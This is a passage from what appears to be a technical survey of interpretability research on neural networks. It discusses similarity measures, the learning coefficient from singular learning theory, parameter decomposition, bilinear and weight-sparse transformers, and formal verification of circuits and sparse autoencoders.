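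Suppose that a layer's second input is always a tenth of its first. A neuron that cannot read the first input can still compute anything based on it by reading the second with a weight ten times as large. On the data, this neuron can do everything that a neuron reading the first input can, even though the two are no longer formally interchangeable. Training usually favours small weights, though, so it tends to assign the feature to the neuron that can represent it with smaller weights. Bürgin and colleagues calculate how large the weights must be for each neuron and argue that features end up in the same neurons in every run only if any other assignment requires clearly larger weights.

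The theory assumes that the inputs lie exactly in a linear subspace. If the theory holds approximately for language models, "neuron 12 detects X" could remain true across training runs for some architectures and be an accident of training for others. Low loss along the path between two networks would not settle this, because it shows only that the networks can be merged.

### Whether different models converge

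Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models become more alike as they improve, because they all learn to represent the same world. Since models can have different numbers of neurons, they compared two models by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both and counting how many were the same. Better vision models agreed more with one another, and better language models agreed more with vision models. But the highest score between language and vision models was only about 0.16 out of 1, which is fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. This is still well above chance, which would be about 0.01 for ten neighbours and a thousand inputs.

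Whether this counts as convergence depends on which differences we ignore. Suppose model A represents four inputs as (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2), (−1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), and model B represents them with the second axis stretched tenfold, as (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Four common measures of similarity give very different results for A and B.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Result for A and B |
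|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | any invertible linear map, shifts | 1 (perfect match) |
| Linear CKA | rotation, overall scale, shifts | 0.28 out of 1 |
| Shared nearest neighbour | rotation, overall scale, shifts | 0 out of 1 |
| Procrustes distance | rotation, shifts | 3.6 (a perfect match is 0) |

Linear CKA compares the dot products between each model's representations of all pairs of inputs. The Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains after rotating one model's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible. Both calculations here first subtract each model's average representation. The first input's nearest neighbour is the second input in A, at a distance of 0.4, but the third input in B.

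The most permissive measures can become meaningless. If each model has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, and its activation vectors are linearly independent, some linear map perfectly matches one model's activations to the other's. A thousand sentences in a model with 4,096 dimensions normally meet these conditions, so a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps would find perfect agreement even between unrelated models. The strictest measures compare exact distances, on which models of different sizes are unlikely to agree. Yao and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge the convergence hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences to ignore.

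Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks wider or deeper can also raise similarity scores by itself. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling the inputs of one model. Most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure then disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. The evidence therefore supports the more limited claim that models match to some extent in which inputs they represent as similar, but not in how far apart they represent them.

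The choice of measure can also matter in practice. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory in language models, discards stored key vectors according to the angles between them. But many sets of key vectors produce the same attention (see the section on parameter symmetries). Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute exactly the same function. The method may still work well, but the angles cannot explain what the attention head computes.

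### Methods that presuppose a shape

A linear probe returns a direction even when the labels are meaningless. In 4,096 dimensions, it can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 examples if their activation vectors are affinely independent. Testing the probe on new examples rules out this kind of false success. Even then, as Lee and colleagues note, researchers cannot rule out a curved representation that fits the feature better unless they try nonlinear alternatives.

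Sparse autoencoders have the same limitation because they represent activations only as sums of directions. An autoencoder could reconstruct the weekday circle very well using seven directions, one for each day. Each direction would look like a separate feature, and the list would not show that the days form a circle. Engels and colleagues found the circle in an autoencoder's dictionary of directions only by comparing the angles between directions and examining them in groups.

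Looking for curves carries the opposite risk, because a smooth closed curve can be drawn through the averages for any seven words, even unrelated ones, in any order. The averages for the days of the week lie nearly on a circle, in calendar order, and that is a real finding about the activations. But the parts of the curve between the days count only as products of the curve-fitting method until someone shows that the model's activations fall there or that moving along them changes the model's output in the expected way.

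## Measurements of flat directions in the loss

Researchers can study a network's weights by changing them slightly and measuring how much the loss rises. Many changes barely affect it. Some, such as rescaling a ReLU neuron, are exact parameter symmetries, which preserve the network's output on every input, while others preserve it only on the data. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, provides a measure of how much the weights can vary with little effect on the loss.

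### The learning coefficient

Consider two models with two weights each, which should output 0 for every input. One is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the other passes a single input through two layers, f(x) = w₂w₁x. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared errors are

w₁² + w₂²  and  w₁²w₂²

The first loss is zero only if both weights are 0, while the second is zero if either of them is. On the square [−1, 1]², the weights with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε for the first model. For the second, they form a cross along the two axes, with area

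4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

| Loss below | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.03 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the first area also falls by a factor of 100. The second falls by a factor of about 6 and then 7, and this factor approaches 10 for very small tolerances. Watanabe showed that the volume of weights within ε of the lowest loss generally follows the law

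V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

when ε is small. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The first loss has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the second has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The law assumes an analytic loss, which a ReLU network need not have.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) applies the same law to a small ball around one solution w*. The resulting exponent, the local learning coefficient λ, is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance halves. If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per direction, a direction in which it rises like w² contributes 1/2 to λ, one in which it rises like w⁴ contributes 1/4, and a free direction contributes nothing. A model with d weights therefore has λ = d/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction. If some directions are flatter, λ is smaller,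 and counting parameters overstates the model's complexity.

A small example is the toy network of Elhage and colleagues with six features in two dimensions. It has 12 weights and 6 biases, so half the parameter count would give λ = 9. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives 8.5 when the features form a hexagon, because rotating the hexagon does not change the loss. If five features form a pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias are also free to vary, and λ falls to 7.

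### The trade-off between loss and complexity

λ matters for learning because of a formula that Watanabe proved for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all weight settings and updates it on n examples. The probability that ends up near a solution w* is higher when the free energy of that neighbourhood is lower, and the free energy is

F = n L(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + smaller terms

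where L(w*) is the average loss per example. The first term rewards accuracy, and λ log n is the complexity term. As *Patterning* (2026) explains, λ determines which of several solutions with equal loss the learner prefers.

Accuracy matters more relative to complexity as the number of examples, n, grows. The hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and the pentagon 0.0687, so the hexagon's advantage in accuracy is 0.0206n, and the penalty for its extra complexity is 1.5 log n. If we treat these losses as negative log probabilities and ignore the smaller terms, the learner switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 450 examples.

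Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, for which nobody has proved such a formula. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that the general connection "remains to be understood". They point out that the toy networks jumped between arrangements of features under both kinds of learning, and estimates of λ changed suddenly at the jumps.

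### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can compute a volume in a space with millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp( −nβ L(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖² )

and compute

λ̂ = nβ (average of L(w) − L(w*))

They set β to 1/log n. The term with γ pulls the samples towards w*. An example with a single weight shows why the estimate works. If the loss is w² and we ignore the pull, the average increase in loss is exactly 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴ it is 1/4, and for an unused weight it is 0.

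To draw the samples, a program starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small step that combines the downhill direction of the loss, the pull back to w* and random noise. It calculates the downhill direction from a small batch of data, so each step takes about as much computation as a training step.

Several things can go wrong. If the steps are too small, the samples do not spread out enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors make it too high or the weights grow without limit. A weak pull can let the samples wander to a region with lower loss than w*, and the estimate may then be negative. A strong pull hides the shape of the loss. For a loss of ½μw², the estimate is

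½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

which is only 1/4 when γ equals nβμ, although λ is 1/2. Lau and colleagues also leave it as a conjecture that, for suitable γ, the pull gives the same λ as the small ball in the definition.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks (networks without σ), where mathematicians have calculated the true learning coefficients, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. For most nonlinear networks the true value is unknown, so researchers can only compare estimates with one another. When they trained the image classifier ResNet18 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimates were lower and the test accuracy was higher. The training loss reached zero in most of these runs, so it could not have distinguished the networks.

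### Stages of training

Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers and divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off. One was a language model with about 3 million weights and two attention layers but no feed-forward layers. It first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. In the next two stages it formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Induction heads depend on heads that attend to the previous token, and these appeared one stage earlier.

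The other transformer, with about 50,000 weights, received pairs of numbers (x, y) from a random linear rule and had to predict the next y. It first learned the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs, then learned to infer the rule from them, and finally specialised in the kinds of rule that occurred in training. For this model, measures based only on the curvature of the loss did not clearly show the boundaries between these stages.

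Most of the stages coincided with a change in what the model did or how it was organised, and other random seeds gave similar stages. However, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and Hoogland and colleagues estimated it throughout training, when the weights are not at a minimum. Their estimates were stable if the pull was strong enough. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have so far matched such changes to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used λ to predict one.

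### Compression

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, relate λ to the length of a message. Suppose a sender transmits a dataset by first sending a model and then the data, encoded with the model's help. Sending the weights less precisely shortens the first part but makes the second longer. The best tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and specifying weights to this tolerance takes about λ log n. Urdshals and colleagues proved that some code of this kind exceeds the length possible with full knowledge of the data's distribution by only

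λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a bounded amount. For a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so each quadratic direction costs about 10 bits. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces their distribution exactly. Neither assumption is realistic for a language model trained on text.

They also measured how well practical compression works on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies (checkpoints) from many points in training. They rounded each weight to one of a fixed number of levels and found the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by at most 0.5. In models with up to 6.9 billion weights, checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more levels. A straight line fitted this relationship with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), but only over a selected range of checkpoints. The estimated λ also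 rises steadily during training, so it would correlate with any other quantity that does the same, even if neither depended on the other.

The theorem does not directly predict this result, because it concerns very small tolerances, and a rise of 0.5 in the loss lowers the model's typical probability for the correct next token by 39%. Urdshals and colleagues report similar results for other tolerances, but their argument linking λ to rounding is informal. Rounding is safe if all the weights that round to the same values lie in the low-loss region, but the argument only compares the volume of that set of weights with the volume of the region. For the loss w₁² on the square above, the region with loss below 0.0001 is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square of the same area has sides of 0.2, so it does not fit inside the strip, and the loss in it can be 100 times the tolerance.

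### Comparing λ with a known circuit

Ideally, the parts of a network whose weights have little freedom would also be the parts that matter for its computation. Ji, Wang and Sun tested whether this holds for Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). Pythia-1B has about a billion weights in 128 attention heads, 16 feed-forward parts and its embeddings. The model had to predict the next closing bracket in strings such as ( [ ] ). They first found a circuit of 26 heads and feed-forward parts without using λ. Removing the subspace in which the circuit stores the open brackets lowered the model's accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size hardly changed it.

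Across all 144 parts of the final model, the rank correlation between a part's estimated λ and the effect of deleting it was 0.64, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the parts in the same order. With brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

In the experiment, the standard sampling method moved weights by several times their typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Adding a pull strong enough to prevent this made the estimate reflect only the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions hardly changed. There, the estimate was almost entirely a count of the directions with high curvature, and it kept growing as they lowered the curvature threshold for counting a direction. In this region, λ added almost nothing to what ordinary curvature measures, and the estimates did not settle on a single value of λ.

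Ji and colleagues repeated the curvature measurements at 154 points in training. When the total curvature of a part changed, the effect of deleting it tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But a part's curvature correlated almost as well (0.50) with the median effect of deleting any part, so most of the relationship was a trend shared by the whole model. Ji and colleagues report that other researchers have applied λ and related methods to a model with 9 billion weights that scores answers, but had no independently established circuit to compare with.

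### Whether a flatter loss means a simpler computation

The coding theorem gives a precise sense in which a lower λ means a simpler solution, but it measures simplicity relative to one architecture. Lau and colleagues show how misleading this can be with a model that has a single weight between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a simple function, such as f₁(x) = x, and let f₂ be a long table of random numbers. Near w = 0, the model differs from the table by a multiple of w⁸, so its squared error against the table grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, its squared error against f₁ grows quadratically with the distance from w = 1, and λ is 1/2. If the mean squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1, the model matches the table with an error below 0.0001 for about 56% of all values of w, and matches f₁ that closely for only about 0.13%. The table has the lower λ but a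 far higher Kolmogorov complexity.

Lau and colleagues call the example contrived because the weights of a real network define an algorithm rather than just mixing two ready-made ones. They think λ could depend less on the architecture in neural networks, which is plausible but still a conjecture.

A second example, from Ji and colleagues, is closer to what happens in networks. Suppose a model should output 1 and computes

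f = a + b − ab

with a = b = 1. Setting either weight to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other acts as a backup. The squared error is (1 − a)²(1 − b)², which has the same shape as w₁²w₂², so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. A model without the backup, f = a, also has λ = 1/2, but m is 1. The backup adds machinery to the computation without raising λ, and the higher multiplicity even lowers the complexity term slightly. A flat loss can therefore indicate redundancy as well as simplicity. Some attention heads in language models do act as backups for others, so researchers cannot dismiss this case as artificial.

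### From free directions to parts of the weights

Even if λ measured simplicity perfectly, a single number would not describe what a network computes. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats free directions as an obstacle to such a description and proposes coordinates that leave some of them out. In the previous section's example, a layer's second input is always a tenth of its first. Adding (1, −10) to a neuron's two input weights therefore doesn't change its output on the data, so any description that gives both weights includes an arbitrary number. Using a single coordinate along the line where the inputs lie removes that number.

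This approach removes only directions that are unnecessary on all the data, and λ likewise depends on the loss averaged over all of it. So a weight that matters for one sentence in a thousand does not count as free, even though it is irrelevant to the other 999. Parameter decomposition tries to use this by splitting the weights into parts so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a version that estimates each part's importance from gradients, keeps the most important parts and trains them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same aims by randomly weakening parts that seem unnecessary.

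Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a whole language model. Earlier work had applied it to at most one layer of GPT-2. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is a small remainder. Each part u_c v_cᵀ reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along another, u_c. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For each token, a second network gives every part an importance g_c between 0 and 1. One may then multiply the part by any number from g_c to 1, so a part with importance 0 can disappear completely and a part with importance 1 must stay as it is.

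Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- the change in the model's predictions when the multipliers are random;
- the change when an adversary chooses the multipliers to do as much damage as possible;
- the total importance of all parts, so that each token needs few of them;
- a penalty on parts that are important for many tokens;
- the size of the remainder Δ.

If the effects of two parts cancel, the adversary can remove just one of them, so the method must count both as important. The penalty on frequent use discourages merging unrelated parts. For example, u v₁ᵀ and u v₂ᵀ could be merged into the single part u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, but this part would be important whenever either of the original parts was.

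The model has four layers and 67 million weights, of which about 28 million lie outside the embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed these 28 million into about 10,000 active parts, and each token needed 205 of them on average. Many parts had a recognisable role, and those in attention layers usually spanned several heads. One pair detects the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited parts by hand, which changed how the model predicts emotions.

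The decomposition is only partly faithful. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With all the parts and no remainder, the loss is 2.72. With only the parts that have an importance above 0, it is 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. An adversary that had 20 steps to choose the multipliers changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, but with 160 steps the divergence rose to 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but it is hard to say how much robustness is enough.

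The parts do not make the full description much shorter, either. Each consists of two vectors with 1,536 to 3,840 numbers in total, so the 10,000 parts contain 15 to 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The description of a single prediction is much shorter, since the parts needed at one token contain 300,000 to 800,000 numbers. That is still too many to read, so the description's usefulness depends on how well researchers can summarise each part in words.

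## Networks redesigned or certified so that a description can be checked

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model that was trained in the ordinary way. Ordinary training does little to favour weights that are easy to describe, so some researchers change the network. They replace a component with one whose mathematics is simpler, or force most of the weights to be zero. Barez and colleagues group weight-sparse training and several related methods under "interpretability by design". Other researchers leave the network unchanged and try to prove that a description holds for every input in a stated set.

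### Layers that compute quadratic forms

The feed-forward part of many current language models is a gated layer. It computes two lists of linear readings, Wx and Vx, passes one of them through a nonlinear function and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, which leave out the nonlinear function:

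g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and a further matrix P turns g(x) into the layer's output. If wₐ and vₐ are row a of W and V, neuron a outputs (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x). The output in any direction u is a weighted sum of these products, with weights cₐ that depend on u and P:

u · P g(x) = Σₐ cₐ (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x) = xᵀBx, with B = Σₐ cₐ wₐvₐᵀ

Since x appears on both sides of B, replacing B by Bᵀ does not change the result. We can therefore use the average of the two, which is symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ of length 1, so

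xᵀBx = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)²

This formula is exact for every input, whereas a ReLU layer needs a separate linear formula for each of its regions. It also removes some arbitrary choices, since doubling wₐ and halving vₐ, or exchanging the two rows, changes the weights but not B. If all the eigenvalues λᵢ are different, the eigenvectors are unique up to sign.

For example, a neuron that multiplies two inputs has the symmetric matrix [0 ½; ½ 0], with eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives

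x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only one input is 1, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the neuron computes AND.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 33 million weights, trained on simple stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It depends on input features for negation and negative sentiment, and neither kind has much effect without the other. The feature's matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The two corresponding eigenvectors predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, and so explain less than half of its variance. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. In larger models, with up to 335 million weights, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only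 inputs on which the feature was active.

The directions u in these language models came from sparse autoencoders, so the description still depends on a dictionary learned from data. Training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. How simple a layer looks can therefore depend on the autoencoder's training time.

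Small image classifiers avoid this problem because each class supplies its own direction. When Pearce and colleagues trained such classifiers on handwritten digits, the most important eigenvectors from different runs had an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. In another test, the labels marked an image "true" if it resembled either a certain picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. One eigenvector, read from the weights alone, was enough to recover this rule, because (e · x)² is large whether the image x matches the eigenvector e or its opposite.

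Eigenvectors are always perpendicular, so they cannot all match features that are not. Suppose a layer computes (f₁ · x)² + (f₂ · x)², where f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, so neither matches a feature. Pearce and colleagues expect this mismatch to limit the method when many eigenvectors matter. Even without attention, two bilinear layers in a row compute a polynomial of degree 4, and 12 layers compute one of degree up to 4,096. The quadratic form therefore describes each layer exactly but gives no short formula for the whole network.

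Using bilinear layers reduces performance only slightly. In transformers with about 30 million weights, trained on the same amount of data, bilinear layers reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common gated layer. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion weights. Its gate uses the function x · sigmoid(βx), which becomes the linear function x/2 when β is 0, so they gradually lowered β to 0 during further training. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy given the same extra training.

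### Removing layer normalisation

Layer normalisation also makes contributions hard to separate, because it rescales each one by an amount that depends on all of them. Baroni, Khara and colleagues removed it from every size of GPT-2 by further training (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). The loss of the largest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, rose by only about 0.03.

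In the resulting models, the next-token scores are a linear function of the final residual stream, so one can calculate the direct contribution of each head or feed-forward layer exactly. Estimates of indirect effects, which pass through later layers, were no more accurate than before, so normalisation was not the main source of their error.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the number of connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually raising the share of zeros. Their sparsest models have about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

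Sparse weights give the residual stream a preferred basis, which it lacks in ordinary transformers. Rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to compensate would preserve the function but make most of the zero weights nonzero. Reordering the coordinates still preserves both the function and the sparsity, because it only moves the zeros.

To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a low enough loss, holding each activation outside the circuit at its average. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on general code. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the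 circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so someone might be able to trace such a circuit from the weights without knowing the task.

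Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the model should fail to close long nested lists correctly. Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in the full model. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests, but does not prove, that they use a similar method.

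Some circuits were less clear. In the more complex tasks, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also did other work. Some nodes had one clear meaning on a task but other meanings on general code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

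Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its loss and its circuits, but it also lengthens a full description, which must specify where the nonzero weights are. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying the locations takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, in addition to its value. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

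Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations in both directions. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar intervention on a second task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

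### Proofs that use a description

A description can also make it easier to prove something about a network. For the parity network in the first section, knowing that the output depends only on the number of ones reduced the number of checks from more than a billion to 31. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of a few numbers, and wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

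With four numbers from 0 to 63, testing every input means running the model on 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of the model. The models have one attention layer, which attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A proof can use this structure to consider only the last number (which sets the attention scores), the largest number and its closest rival, and assume the worst case for everything else. That leaves roughly 64³ (about 262,000) combinations. The accuracy it guarantees is lower than the exact accuracy because the worst cases for different parts of the model cannot always occur together.

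Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model and generally gave weaker guarantees, while more faithful descriptions gave stronger ones. Proofs are a demanding test of a description because omitting part of the computation either leaves the proof with many cases to check or weakens its guarantee. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied this test to networks that compose permutations.

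Small irregularities in the weights were a major difficulty. Suppose that 100 weights each differ from a simple pattern by 0.01. If the differences have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a short proof that ignores the individual signs must allow for a sum as large as 1. Such allowances grow from layer to layer, so a description can be accurate in practice and still yield a useless guarantee.

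### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit on a finite list of inputs, but the circuit could differ from the network on inputs between them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked circuits over whole regions of inputs using neural network verifiers, which are programs that try to prove a property for every input in a continuous set. Exact verification is NP-hard, so practical verifiers usually compute a region that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may also include outputs the network can't produce.

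One way to do this is to replace each nonlinear step with a line and a margin of error. For inputs between −1 and 1, for instance, σ(x) lies within ¼ of ½x + ¼. If a verifier compares two identical copies of this neuron, the lines cancel but the margins add up, so it can only prove that the copies differ by at most ½, even though the true difference is 0. Failing to prove agreement this way therefore doesn't show that two networks differ.

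Hadad and colleagues place the network and the circuit side by side as one larger network, and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs. They use this arrangement for two guarantees:

- **Inputs:** the circuit's output stays within a set error of the network's for every input in the region.
- **Patching:** the circuit's output stays within a set error whatever values the rest of the network takes, provided some input in the region can produce them.

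The second guarantee addresses the problem that a circuit's error depends on how researchers replace the rest of the network.

They also distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. Their example is a network that outputs the XOR of six components: x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network computes x₂.

| Type of minimality | Requirement | Example of a faithful circuit |
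|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks it | the first five components |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | x₂, x₁, x₁ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | x₁, x₁ XOR x₂ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | x₂ |

The locally minimal circuit is three times as large as necessary because its two copies of x₁ cancel. This cannot happen if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, because every locally minimal circuit is then also subset-minimal, and testing the removal of one component at a time is enough. Hadad and colleagues call this condition monotonicity and study when their guarantees satisfy it.

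Finding even a locally minimal circuit takes a lot of computation, because the repeated deletion search from the section on the computation needed to find a description must solve a verification problem at every step instead of running the network once. Hadad and colleagues applied their methods to standard image classifiers from verification research. They report that their circuits have much stronger guarantees than circuits found by sampling, some of which stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input. A circuit with such a guarantee may still not be unique. In the example with two copies of x₁ XOR x₂, either copy can be paired with x₁.

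### Stand-in networks under small changes

Researchers usually build circuits for large language models from the features of a stand-in network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which reconstructs the output of a feed-forward layer from its input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable these features are and tried to prove how closely the stand-ins match the model.

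They chose a word with many meanings in each of a set of Wikipedia sentences. Then they replaced one earlier word with a synonym, replaced all the earlier content words, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features at the chosen word before and after each change, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. If two lists share 10 features, for example, this overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the averages over all layers for sparse autoencoders.

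| Model | One synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Transcoders were not consistently better or worse. With one synonym, their overlap was 0.79 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Gemma 2.

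These numbers overstate how much ordinary paraphrases change the features. Ladner and Althoff drew the smallest box containing the activations of all versions of a sentence, then searched the whole box for the point with the least overlap. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a box around two activations can have 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, only two of which belong to actual sentences. In their main example, about the word "culture", such a search also produced the point where all four biology-related features drop out of the eight most active. The results show that the features are unstable near real activations, but not how often a real paraphrase changes them this much.

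The proofs use the same boxes. Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the model if every coordinate of its output is within δ of the model's everywhere in the box. The largest error found by an attack is a lower bound on the smallest such δ, and a verifier gives an upper bound. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the upper bound at layer 1 was below 1 for a typical sentence. Both bounds rose in later layers, so imprecise verification does not fully explain the growing error.

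They then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the region that contains its possible errors. This reduced the verified limit on the error by about 90%, and the number of active features per input from 74 to 14. But the limit was still large: about 50 for the median sentence, where the box extends at most 0.69 from its centre in any coordinate. For a quarter of the sentences, the limit was above 870.

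Retraining also makes the autoencoder less accurate near the original input. When Ladner and Althoff used boxes of a fixed size instead, the median verified errors were as follows.

| Distance from the original activation, per coordinate | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |

The retrained autoencoder is therefore a worse description of a single activation but a more reliable one of its wider surroundings.

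Even after retraining, only 2 to 3 of the original top 20 features could be guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. A feature is guaranteed to stay if fewer than 20 other features can reach its lowest possible value anywhere in the box. More features may actually stay, because this condition treats each feature's range separately.

Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its most likely next token in 21% of cases, so a faithful stand-in should sometimes change too. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of guaranteed features to this fragility, which is reasonable, but they did not measure how many features a perfect description of GPT-2 would keep. Stability also does not prove faithfulness because, as they point out, a stand-in that always produced the same harmless features would be perfectly stable and useless.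 And even if two autoencoders both had small verified errors, they could still reconstruct the same activations with different features.

### Sizes reached so far

The largest networks in this work have a few billion weights, but the results for them are much more limited than those for small networks.

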